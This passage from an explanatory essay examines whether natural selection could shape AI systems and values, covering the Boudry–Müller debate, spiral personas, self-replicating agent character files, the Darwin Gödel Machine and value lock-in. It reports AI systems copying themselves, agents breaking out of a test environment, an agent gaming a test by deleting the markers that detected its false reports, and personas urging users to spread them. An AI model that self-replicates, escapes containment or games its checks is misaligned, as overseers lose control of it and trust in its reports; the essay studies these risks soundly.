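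Boudry replied in May 2026, in an essay that Quillette published as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. In his own version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that chess programs, which developers have selected for strength for decades, now far surpass any grandmaster and are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But if developers have selected for the wrong thing, an agent that writes software and spends money has more ways to cause harm than a chess program, which can only choose moves.

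Another dispute concerns who the breeders are. Many developers publish their models' parameters, so hobbyists and criminals can modify the models too. Müller and colleagues argue that a company might select for obedience while online platforms select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries select for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that thousands of independent farmers with different wishes bred the world's crops, and that having many breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. If adversaries breed AI for attacks, he says, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with addictive cigarettes.

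This reply explains who would be responsible, but a manipulative chatbot misleads its users just as badly whether a company chose the trait or it spread through blind competition. The difference matters more for prevention, because a company can change what it selects for.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say language models already deceive people. Boudry thinks models mostly continue the kinds of story in their training data, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say. He adds that developers retrain models that behave this way, which should make deception a disadvantage. But retraining can only have this effect on deception that developers notice.

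PNAS published a short version of Boudry's case in July 2026, along with an answer. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

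In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders shaped dogs for millennia without understanding their genes. That is true, but breeding was not always safe, and he and Friederich had already noted that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties. He also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems that struggle to survive.

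A commenter on the essay pointed to a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. By this account, the agents acted outside their developer's control. But the commenter describes no differences that one copy passed on to the next, and natural selection cannot accumulate changes without them.

Boudry agrees that people should not release self-replicating AI into the wild, but expects that somebody eventually will. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how close an ecosystem scenario is and how bad it would be. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest measuring how close it is. Risk assessors now check whether a model is capable or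 deceptive, and Rana and Singh propose that they also check whether the system around it has what it needs to evolve.

### Preferences without a drive to survive

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI systems lack the kind of values that make animals compete. An organism dies unless it keeps taking in food and repairing itself. Natural selection has therefore given animals internal signals that reject bad actions before those actions can kill them. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such signals "vicarious selectors", and Heylighen traces human values back to them.

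A language model does not keep itself running. Data centre staff keep the power on, and the model does nothing to restore it if it fails. Training teaches models to prefer some answers to others, but Heylighen calls these "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". He concludes that models have no drive to dominate and no feelings, because nothing that happens can be good or bad for them. He thinks the real danger comes from selection for usefulness, which rewards flattery. He cites reports of chatbots that encouraged people's delusions, in some cases until those people killed themselves.

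Heylighen also rejects the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He argues that no mind can evaluate every possible action in the real world, so an intelligent system needs a rich set of values to judge what is relevant. Language models absorb such values from human writing. But people can't evaluate every action either, and some still devote their lives to money or power. A mind can pursue a narrow goal without working out the best way to achieve it.

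Even if Heylighen is right that today's models lack inherent values, natural selection does not require them. Spiegelman's RNA evolved without any. Heylighen's argument concerns what past selection has failed to put into AI systems, and future selection could be different. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing power, and stopped running when the money ran out, would be much closer to the precarious life that he considers the source of values.

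### Humans and AI as a single unit

So far the debate has treated humans as breeders or rivals of AI. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey proposed that humans and AI could merge into one thing that natural selection acts on. He developed the idea with Michael Hochberg in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). The cells of plants and animals descend from such a merger, between two kinds of microbe that once reproduced separately.

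Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes. On the first, AI systems last for a long time and change how people live, but do not reproduce. Rainey places today's language models on this route because developers repeatedly retrain and update them. The models might affect which people have children, but would have no descendants of their own. However, *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that selection does not need reproduction, and Arthur argues the same for single things that keep changing.

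On the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve on their own, and then they and humans come to depend on each other. On the third, society ensures that every child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Families would then pass on combinations of person and AI, and selection could act on these combinations if some left more descendants than others. Human genes would not need to change, as long as the AI systems were reliably passed on by this rule.

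Rainey notes that parents already hand down devices, accounts and settings. Nobody has shown that families with one kind of AI have more children because of it. Technology also changes so much within a human generation that a child's AI might share only stored memories and preferences with the parents' AI.

Companies could change faster. They compete, but they seldom produce new companies that closely resemble them. Rainey suggests this could change if a company kept its knowledge, routines and training methods in an AI system it could copy. Each copy could recruit new staff and start a similar company. Competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and those companies would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's instructions.

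The partners in a merger can have unequal roles. One of the two ancient microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which regulates the whole cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI. He calls the analysis speculative, and no combination of humans and AI has yet met all three of Lewontin's conditions as a unit.

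### What companies and users have favoured

There is more evidence about the AI models and characters that people already use. It is strongest where humans do the selecting.

| What might evolve | Variation | Heredity | Differences in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that companies release | Documented | Documented, since developers reuse data and designs | Documented, but people decide |
| Characters that users spread | Documented | Shown in an experiment, uncertain in ordinary use | Assumed |
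| Agents whose character is in files | Documented | Documented for the files, less certain for behaviour | Assumed |

Flattery is the clearest case of selection for a bad trait. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that praised users' ideas extravagantly. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI's safety team had objected but that people who tried the version came back more often. OpenAI withdrew it within days, after public complaints. The company first selected for a trait users liked, then selected against it once the harm was obvious, which fits both Hendrycks's worry and the domestication reply.

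GPT-4o also benefited from people's attachment to it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back after users protested. Hendrycks had predicted that AI systems would last longer if they made people reluctant to switch them off. The protests didn't require any planning by the model.

Companies also compete to build models that behave well. Boudry cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that commercial pressure has produced better alignment tools and that newer models score higher on alignment tests. These scores are evidence of domestication, but they don't distinguish real improvement from skill at passing tests.

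### Characters that users spread

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes chatbot characters that seem to use people to spread. In spring 2025, users began reporting that a persona had "awakened" in their chatbot. Many of these personas wrote about spirals, so Lopez calls them "spiral personas". Users and personas often formed close relationships, which many called "dyads", and some became romantic.

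The persona then often proposed a project to the user, such as publishing a manifesto, campaigning for AI rights or posting "seeds", short texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports a project in about 30% of cases. Users also pasted their chatbots' messages into online discussions so that two personas could talk to each other, and one user joked that people had become "copy and paste bots".

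Lopez traces almost all of the personas to ChatGPT, and probably to GPT-4o. She found that users fairly often carried a persona to another company's model, frequently at the persona's suggestion. Most cases seemed parasitic to her, but she says many were fairly harmless and psychosis was the exception. Some users may simply have believed the personas were conscious and wanted to help them.

Personas certainly varied, but it is less clear that one descended from another. GPT-4o may have produced similar personas whenever people had similar conversations with it, just as people who copy a five-pointed star draw the star they already know. This would explain why spirals appeared so often, even if the seeds had no effect. Personas also moved to other models, which is better evidence of inheritance, though those models had learned from much of the same human writing.

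*Persona self replication experiment* showed that such inheritance is possible. Researchers had a persona from an online community direct its own transfer to an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and to Llama, a model from Meta. The persona survived both transfers, and the original had difficulty telling the GPT-4o copy from itself. But the researchers started the process, and a persona's opinion of its own copy is weak evidence that the copy is accurate.

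There is no good evidence about fitness. Nobody has counted how many new personas each seed produced, or checked whether some seeds produced more because of their content. If personas spread only through projects, and 30% of personas start a project, each project would have to produce more than three new personas on average for the total to keep growing. Otherwise the personas would depend on chatbots producing new ones unprompted.

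*Persona Parasitology* uses the comparison with parasites to predict that, if selection is at work, later seeds should spread better than earlier ones, even in the same model and among similar users. A rise in the number of personas would not by itself show selection, because GPT-4o was also gaining users and attention.

### Agents whose character is a text file

Spiral personas need people to copy them, but some newer agents might not. OpenClaw is free software that lets a language model carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. An OpenClaw agent gets its personality, values and communication style from a text file that it reads at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, so anyone who edits the file changes the agent's character.

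In March 2026, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax warned in *Personality Self-Replicators* that AI agents could spread in ways that are hard to control. In what eggsyntax calls "personality self-replication", an agent copies the few small files that define its character to another place and starts the copy running, without needing people to spread it. The copy can use a model that somebody else runs, so the agent doesn't need to copy a leading AI model, which is difficult because such models are enormous and their developers guard them.

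Two of Lewontin's conditions, variation and heredity, are easy to confirm for character files. People write many different files, and a computer copies a file exactly. In *Famous Souls*, for example, Gonçalo Reis announces a free collection of ten ready-made characters, most of them jokes about famous people. Behaviour is inherited less exactly, since the same file may produce a different character on a different model.

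In collections like this, people do the selecting by downloading the characters they like. For a feral population to evolve, agents would have to keep copying themselves without supervision, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. eggsyntax describes such a population as a risk but does not report that one exists.

If one did appear, it would probably be closer to Godfrey-Smith's paradigm cases than spiral personas are. A character passed on in a few short files goes through a narrow bottleneck, much as an animal begins as a single cell. A small change of wording will often change an agent's behaviour only slightly, which would let improvements accumulate. Agents could also rewrite their own files deliberately. But they would still depend on the companies or individuals who run the models, much as Spiegelman's RNA depended on the enzyme in the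 tube.

### AI systems that help to design AI

Deliberate redesign is already common in AI development. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. But people still decide which models to train and release, so this remains a breeder scenario.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, shows how such a process can work on a small scale. It keeps an archive of agents that write software, picks one, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests whether the new agent is useful enough to keep. Because the agents modify agents, an improvement in programming can also make later improvements easier. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests (fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises) and so still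 decided which agents had descendants.

Even with control over the tests, researchers did not always get the result they intended. In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues tried to breed agents that would stop falsely reporting that they had used software tools. One agent, like Ofria's programs, succeeded at the test without solving the problem. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false reports.

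AI systems might eventually choose the tests as well. In Harris's model, humans keep the power to allocate computing resources even after programs start designing their own successors, but humans could delegate that decision too. Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems in charge of their own evolution would plan it intelligently, so selection would still not be blind. But dogs became tame because tameness suited the people who bred them, and an AI system would likewise select for whatever suited its own preferences, including any its developers had failed to notice.

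## Could competition between values be ended?

Laws and taxes might change which minds are fit, as dog breeders did with dogs by choosing which ones had puppies, but on a much larger scale. Bostrom argues that if competition leads by default to the futures he fears, in which minds lose consciousness or enjoyment, people can avoid them only by taking control of their own evolution. He thinks only a "singleton" could do this, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that included some way to enforce itself.

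### Changing what is fit

An alternative is to stop dangerous kinds of mind from appearing. Uploads could prevent copying errors by checking each copy against the original, but this would not stop new kinds of mind from arising through learning or from combining mental modules. Preventing these might require banning experiments and new forms of organisation, which Bostrom considers bad in itself. Besides, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, and he sees no ethical way to remove them from the population.

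He would therefore have a singleton tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that keep their consciousness and pastimes. A singleton could also ban outsourcing, but society would lose less under a tax because people would still outsource where they gained most from it. A small gap in growth requires only a small tax. If one group grows by 2.0% per period and another by 1.9%, taking a twentieth of the faster group's growth would make them equal. If the groups are the same size and the slower one receives the money, a fortieth is enough. A tax on workers who could double their numbers every day would have to take almost everything they earned beyond their running costs.

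Bostrom doubts that people who value conscious minds would pay enough for them without a subsidy. If a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. The minds then disappear, although they would all have preferred that everyone pay a share.

### Why one country could not do it alone

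A single country could use the same taxes and subsidies, but it would produce less than it could. Selection would then act between countries. Those that cared only about output would grow faster, and the others would dwindle, disappear or abandon their policies. Bostrom adds that they might abandon them well before losing, if they could foresee the outcome. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can produce less than its maximum without being outcompeted.

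However, slower growth need not mean defeat for a country that nobody could invade, though Bostrom doubts that such security would last.

He also concedes that conscious, pleasure-loving minds might survive an all-out war. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Rival alliances would then compete for members, and some of the pleasure-loving minds might join the winning side on favorable terms. But the winning alliance would itself be a singleton, formed through war.

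A singleton would also have to enforce its laws across space for millions of years. Bostrom suggests that it send out only colonists who fundamentally want to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. Checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. If every colony founds two more, the number of new colonies doubles each generation, so the chance of defection must more than halve each time for the expected number of rebellions per generation to fall. One rebellion could restart the competition, especially if defenders had the advantage in space, because the singleton could not retake the colony.

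### Three safeguards

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, though not necessarily a bad one. The definition excludes compromises between the most powerful groups and competition set up for a purpose, such as elections. His model has three stages, each with a possible way to avoid such a future. A world government might prevent it. Failing that, many powers might coordinate strongly enough to prevent it. If they don't, defenders might have such an advantage that each group could ignore its rivals.

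History gives mixed evidence about world government. The largest political units have grown from bands of hunters to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government might form if national elites gradually handed over power, if a new ideology spread as unexpectedly as Islam did in the seventh century, or if one country conquered the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. If the country's output grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world's, its share would rise to only about 76%, though that might still be enough. The government would then have to last, and even a million years is a small part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

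Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

Countries find it harder to trust one another. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide some disputed land accordingly. The stronger country is now even stronger and can demand more. Assadi describes two possible remedies. Countries could deposit money that they would lose by breaking a treaty, or they could build machines together to enforce it. But one side might tamper with the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked innocent but secretly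 let a country cheat. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve the problem by showing one another their code. Assadi is unconvinced, because AI systems may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

A strong defence could protect a way of life without any agreement between rivals. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across most of the world, but for a long time they could not reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some people still live by hunting and gathering. Distance in outer space might offer similar protection.

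Bostrom and Assadi disagree less than they seem to. A stable alliance of the leading powers would be a singleton in Bostrom's terms and strong coordination in Assadi's. They differ mainly over whether a group could keep its values by defending itself well enough while competition continued outside.

### Working out the odds

Assadi turns the three stages into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

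If each of these probabilities is 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. If they are all equal, each must be below about 22% for the product to be under 1%. Assadi argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident that at least one safeguard will exist, though he does not defend any particular estimate.

The calculation assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. If there is a 20% chance that one of these happens, the 12.5% falls to 10%. The true figure could also be much higher than the bound, because a world government might let competition continue. If half the futures with a safeguard were evolutionary anyway, the total would be about 56%.

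Choosing the three probabilities separately would be a mistake. Conquest is easier when attackers have the advantage, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defenders have it. Suppose attackers and defenders are equally likely to have the advantage, and a world government forms in 80% of the cases that favour attackers but 20% of those that favour defenders. Half of all cases then have no world government, and attackers have the advantage in a fifth of those. With a 50% chance that coordination fails, the bound drops to 5%.

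The bound also depends on the assumption that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. Patient agents might compete as hard as anyone and still keep their original purpose. Values might also pass from one generation to the next so unreliably that selection hardly affected them. That might still lead to a world nobody wanted, but competition would not be the cause.

Competition might even favour values that people would have chosen. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that human kindness came from harsh competition, because groups that cooperated beat groups that fought among themselves. He thinks large numbers of competing AI systems could develop similar values if they had roughly equal power, dealt with one another repeatedly and remembered who had cheated. Such cooperation would offer little to anyone too weak to be a useful partner.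 It could also fail among very intelligent minds. Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for people who can't calculate exactly when stealing would benefit them, and a mind that could calculate this would not need the rule.

If these possibilities together had a 40% chance of preventing an evolutionary future after the three safeguards failed, the probability of that future would fall from 12.5% to 7.5%.

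### How values could become fixed

Values have always changed partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that this could end soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work. The result would be "lock-in", in which some values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time.

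The essay describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies of the AGI in many places. Copies in use would change as they learned, so officials could reload the original to check that the working copies still had the same goals. The essay compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's military AI.

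Rulers might also stop ageing. If Stalin had been able to run as software, he could have stayed in power indefinitely and staffed the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Rulers who designed their citizens would not need secret police, because they could create people who sincerely supported them. Free societies could also make their values permanent, if they gave every new mind the prevailing moral views.

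None of this technology has to exist when the process begins. A government that could probably hold power for ten years might use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if each stage is safer than the one before. A government with a 90% chance of surviving each stage would have about a 6% chance of surviving the 27 stages needed to last a billion years. If its risk of failure started at 10% and halved with each stage, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

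Even supporters of the idea of lock-in have found it hard to defend in detail. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists it among the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

### Why competition might continue

Exact copying keeps a value from changing, but it does not stop other values from spreading faster. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggested that natural selection would continue among undying institutions with conflicting values. The Price equation supports this suggestion, since perfect copying removes its transmission term and leaves only the selection term. Lock-in therefore also requires a single dominant power, a binding agreement or a defence that lets each institution keep what it has. Forethought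 thinks one country or alliance will probably become dominant, and that star systems may be easy to defend.

Preserving values could also be a disadvantage, because agents who don't mind what their successors value are spared the effort of checking those values. Even a small advantage would compound over many generations.

Complete carelessness would not win either, because careless agents would often have successors unlike them, including careful ones. Selection would favour some intermediate level of care, so values would keep varying and competition would always have something to act on. The most powerful countries today are not the ones that try hardest to control their citizens' opinions, and some colonies that broke away from their parent countries have become very influential.

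Much depends on how difficult the checks are. Comparing two copies of a file takes almost no effort, but it may be very hard to show that an unfamiliar kind of mind will keep an old purpose. Competition should therefore affect values most while there are new designs to try and unclaimed resources to seize. Once nothing was left to invent, careful agents would no longer fall behind. Forethought likewise expects values to become more stable at that point.

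But locking in values at that stage might preserve the results of competition instead of preventing them. Assadi points out that competition could change what people value before anyone gets a chance to choose the future.

### Cells, hives and a planet

In biology, a larger unit can restrain competition among its parts. Honeybee workers can lay eggs, but other workers eat most of these eggs. In the human body, a damaged cell that begins to divide out of control will often destroy itself, or the immune system may kill it. These controls usually work, but about one person in five develops cancer, in which a line of cells evolves ways around them.

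A singleton would have two disadvantages compared with a body. Tumours almost always die with the person, and each child starts again from a single cell, but a singleton that lost control might have no way to start again. Selection among many bodies has also improved their defences against cancer over millions of years. Elephants, for example, have far more cells than people and carry about 20 copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while humans carry one from each parent. There would be no earlier singletons for selection to act on, so the founders would have to get the design right by planning.

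Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, is more optimistic about larger units, arguing that evolution tends to combine small units into bigger cooperative ones. Molecules formed simple cells, simple cells formed complex cells, and complex cells formed animals, which then formed societies. Human bands joined into tribes, kingdoms and nations. Larger units can divide work and command more resources, but members who take the benefits without contributing would normally ruin such units.

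Stewart attributes the success of cooperative organisations to "management", by which he means anything with the power to reward cooperation and suppress free riders. A government does this from above, while in an insect colony it is done by tendencies that every member inherits. He expects the next step to be a planet-wide cooperative organisation.

Stewart admits that natural selection will not produce a global organisation. Earlier steps towards larger-scale cooperation happened because many groups competed and the more cooperative ones won, but Earth can have only one global organisation at a time, so people would have to build it deliberately. The trend he describes therefore shows that cooperation can grow in scale, but gives little reason to expect the last step. Earlier steps also left the new, larger units competing with each other, and a united Earth would avoid this competition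 only if it had no rivals in space.

### The price of control

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require much control over competition, at least to stop locust-like values. This could mean forbidding people to create agents with such values, or limiting reproduction, technology, military power and the settlement of space. He finds such control frightening, and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also warns that people tend to support control while picturing their favourite version of it, and may end up with a much worse one.

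Tyranny is the clearest danger. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. People who seek that much power may also be unusually cruel or vain. Forethought notes that a world dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument. Assadi thinks encouraging coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government.

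A singleton could also fail through stagnation. Carlsmith lists the risks as incompetence, uniformity, monopolistic exclusion of newcomers and an end to learning and experiment. Governments now suffer if they fall behind their neighbours, but a world government would have none. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that stagnation might even suit the leaders of a totalitarian world state, because they would find it easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threatened them.

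Bostrom replies that a singleton could allow experiments and step in only if something went wrong. To do that well, it would have to judge correctly what counted as going wrong. A world government that had permanently fixed the prevailing moral views of 1700 would have protected slavery, and might have treated the campaign to abolish it as something going wrong.

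## Does survival make a value worth holding?

Slavery lasted for thousands of years and existed in most parts of the world, but hardly anyone considers that a reason to bring it back. Whether a value will last, whether it is good, and whether people should adopt it are separate questions. Someone might admire the Shakers' celibacy, for example, and still advise against it for a community that hoped to last.

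### Huxley and Moore on "the fittest"

In *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley accepted that people's moral feelings had evolved, but argued that their immoral feelings had evolved too, so their natural origin supports both equally. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he wrote. He added that even a complete account of how the sense of beauty evolved would not make anything more or less beautiful.

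Huxley also blamed the word "fittest", which suggests "best", even though which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, its fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. If it warmed, perhaps only jungle animals could live in the Thames valley.

T. H. Huxley concluded that societies improve by fighting natural selection and by "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Leslie Stephen replied in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893) that this was not a cheerful prospect, since human ethics might not survive a conflict with the rest of nature. Stephen was questioning whether goodness will last, but even if it doesn't, whatever outlasts it is not good merely because it survived.

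Huxley weakened his own case by saying that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to what brings success in the struggle for existence. If that were true, survival would be a reliable guide to value, because people could infer that whatever survived was bad. In fact, cooperation often brings success, as it did for some of Vallinder and Hughes's AI agents.

The philosopher G. E. Moore distinguished survival from worth more exactly in "Naturalistic Ethics", a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He criticized the "naturalistic fallacy", the mistake of treating "good" as if it meant the same as some other property, such as "pleasant" or "more evolved". His main example was Herbert Spencer, the philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". Spencer argued that conduct becomes more peaceful and cooperative in the later stages of evolution, then concluded that such conduct "gains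 ethical sanction". Moore objected that Spencer had shown only that this conduct was more evolved. It might also be better, but Spencer had not proved it.

Moore acknowledged that Spencer elsewhere held a different view, that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. On that view, evolution is at most a poor sign of what is good, because more life need not mean more pleasure. Five million people with one unit of pleasure each have half the total pleasure of one million people with ten units each. Bostrom's uploads, which copy themselves until they can barely pay for their computing power, would resemble the larger population.

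In *On the Darwinian View of Progress* (London Review of Books, 1992), the economist Amartya Sen gives a harsher example. Suppose tyrants keep a group of people in inhuman conditions, and over many generations the group evolves into useful slaves who survive stubbornly and reproduce very fast. Their fitness has risen, but Sen doubts that anyone must call this progress. He points out that people already do much the same to the animals they eat.

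Moore did allow the theory of evolution one modest use in ethics, which is to help people discover what they can achieve and how.

### Hanson's advice to people who want lasting influence

Hanson's case for adaptive values is of this modest kind. In *Neo Social Darwinism*, he argues that people who want to promote some goal X long after they die must now promote things that will tend to serve X later, and that can last or lead to other things that last. Natural selection is the main explanation of what lasts, so they should learn from it. For example, someone who wants people to treat animals well in a thousand years would need to know which kinds of movement retain their members' children as members.

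Hanson thinks there is little influence over such long periods from other ways to affect the future, such as living a very long time, making durable objects or arranging long-term contracts. Founding a religion or an organisation may have more influence, but he counts that as part of cultural evolution, not an alternative to it.

People who care only about the present can ignore this advice. Hanson compares them to a drug addict who seeks pleasure now and may die within months. The comparison is unfair, because the addict shortens his own life, whereas a woman who dies content at 90 loses nothing if her values die out later. Hanson admits that few people care much about what happens after they die, and that it is therefore reasonable to suspect that evolutionary arguments are excuses. He replies that the same suspicion applies to every argument that appeals to the distant future.

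For those who do care, the advice leaves open how much of a value to give up so that the rest can last. Suppose a movement that helps strangers generously has a 10% chance of lasting a thousand years, and one that helps them half as much has a 30% chance. The expected good from the second movement in that distant future is one and a half times that from the first. A third movement might have a 90% chance because it helps nobody, but its survival would do strangers no good. Adaptiveness therefore matters only while what survives still does what its founders cared about.

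Hanson describes the opposite mistake in *On Evolved Values*. People might succeed in making the colour purple more common while the habits that led them to promote it died out. They would seem to be winning for a while, but purple would eventually decline too.

He expects people who use his approach to lose sight of the difference between means and ends. Evolutionary considerations will affect their plans so heavily, he writes, that evolving well "will seem a lot like an ultimate end". This is a serious danger, because a movement whose members forgot why they wanted it to last could end up helping nobody.

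Hanson also answers the charge that he commits the naturalistic fallacy, saying that it counts equally against any other concrete claim about what is good. He is partly right, since Moore used the charge against appeals to pleasure as well as appeals to evolution. But if no such claim is true by definition, each needs support, and a forecast of what will survive does not provide it. Advice about means doesn't need that support, because the person receiving it has already chosen the goal.

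### Two writers who go further

The philosopher Nick Land, who has written in support of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement, accepts the label "social Darwinist". In his essay "Hell-Baked" he defines this as the view that Darwinian processes "have no limits relative to us", and infers that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He thinks ages of slaughter produced intelligence and other human abilities, which decay when competition relaxes. He also believes that markets and machines, which began as ways to meet human needs, now pursue growth for its own sake, and he sees efforts to reverse this as a defence of stupidity.

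In another essay, "Will-to-Think", Land imagines that somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land argues that if Gandhi refuses, he is trusting something other than intelligence to tell him what is right. Land calls this self-contradictory and says history shows it can't be sustained.

Even if Land's history is accurate, it doesn't follow that the slaughter should continue. Surgeons learned a great deal from treating wounded soldiers, but they don't need more wars to keep learning. The pill argument is stronger, since anyone who wants to do the right thing has a reason to want to think more clearly. But Gandhi could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out which changes to his values would be improvements.

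Land's respect for intelligence can also conflict with his respect for selection. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that a simple blight could spread through the galaxies faster than any thinking civilisation. If so, anyone who valued intelligence would have to resist the blight, even though selection favoured it.

The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1955) offered a gentler picture in *The Phenomenon of Man*. The biologist Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson, summarises it in the book's introduction. In Teilhard's view, matter organises itself into ever more complex units, from atoms and cells to brains and societies, and consciousness intensifies with complexity. Because the Earth is a sphere, human ideas can't keep spreading outwards, so they meet and combine into a single web of thought, the "noosphere", which is heading for a final state he called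 Omega. In *Some Reflections on Progress*, he complained that it had become "good form" to mistrust faith in the future.

Teilhard put his hopes in union more than in the elimination of rivals, so he had no reason to admire a mindless replicator. But he took the direction of evolution as a guide to where humanity should go. Dawkins called Teilhard's book "the quintessence of bad poetic science", according to an encyclopedia article on it, *The Phenomenon of Man* (2019). Julian Huxley, though an admirer, suggested that complexity might be necessary for minds to evolve without causing them.

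Moore had made a more basic objection half a century earlier. Life became more complex under particular conditions, and under others the same laws of nature would produce decline. Spiegelman's shrinking RNA is a small example. Even if consciousness keeps growing, the growth could include a great deal of suffering, so somebody would still have to judge which experiences are good.

### What copying is worth

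Gómez-Emilsson uses experience as the standard for whether a value is worth holding. He describes replicators as "valueless patterns" that are good at copying themselves, and he thinks ethics is fundamentally a contest between them and minds that care about well-being. In his view, older moral ideas are confused versions of this contest, and pure replicators can exploit the confusion. Ideologies, for example, redefine good and evil to recruit people who believe in a battle between them. He also criticizes people who say that good needs evil to balance it, since some of them use this idea to excuse factory farming.

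His standard, that only experience matters, needs a defence as much as Spencer's did. Someone who values knowledge or wilderness for its own sake will reject it. But that person also has no reason to value copying, and a trillion copies of a program that felt and discovered nothing would be worthless to both of them.

Selection would not necessarily produce a bad world. Assadi treats fitness and desirability as different properties that may be related, since today's world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolution, but he finds it strange to assume that they always go together. He also points out that the best possible future could be many times better than a merely good one. If the best were worth 100 and competition led to a future worth 5, people might be glad to live there, although 95% of the possible value would be lost. An evolutionary future could therefore be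 pleasant and still count as value erosion.

### If our own values evolved

Selection helped to produce our present values, and anyone who defends them against selection has to account for that. Sen calls it a non sequitur to conclude, as some people do, that human reasoning can't properly serve any purpose beyond the survival and reproduction it evolved to support. Colour vision may have evolved to help animals find prey and avoid predators, but people can still use it to enjoy a Cézanne.

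Sen rejects the argument that evolved creatures are bound to approve of evolution's results. People hate pain even though it helps them survive, and the Buddha left his princely home in dismay at disease, old age and death. The engineer Adrian Bowyer objected in a letter to the London Review of Books that people have evolved the ability to analyse evolution but can't escape it. He may be right, but people can still dislike evolution's results and can sometimes change how it works.

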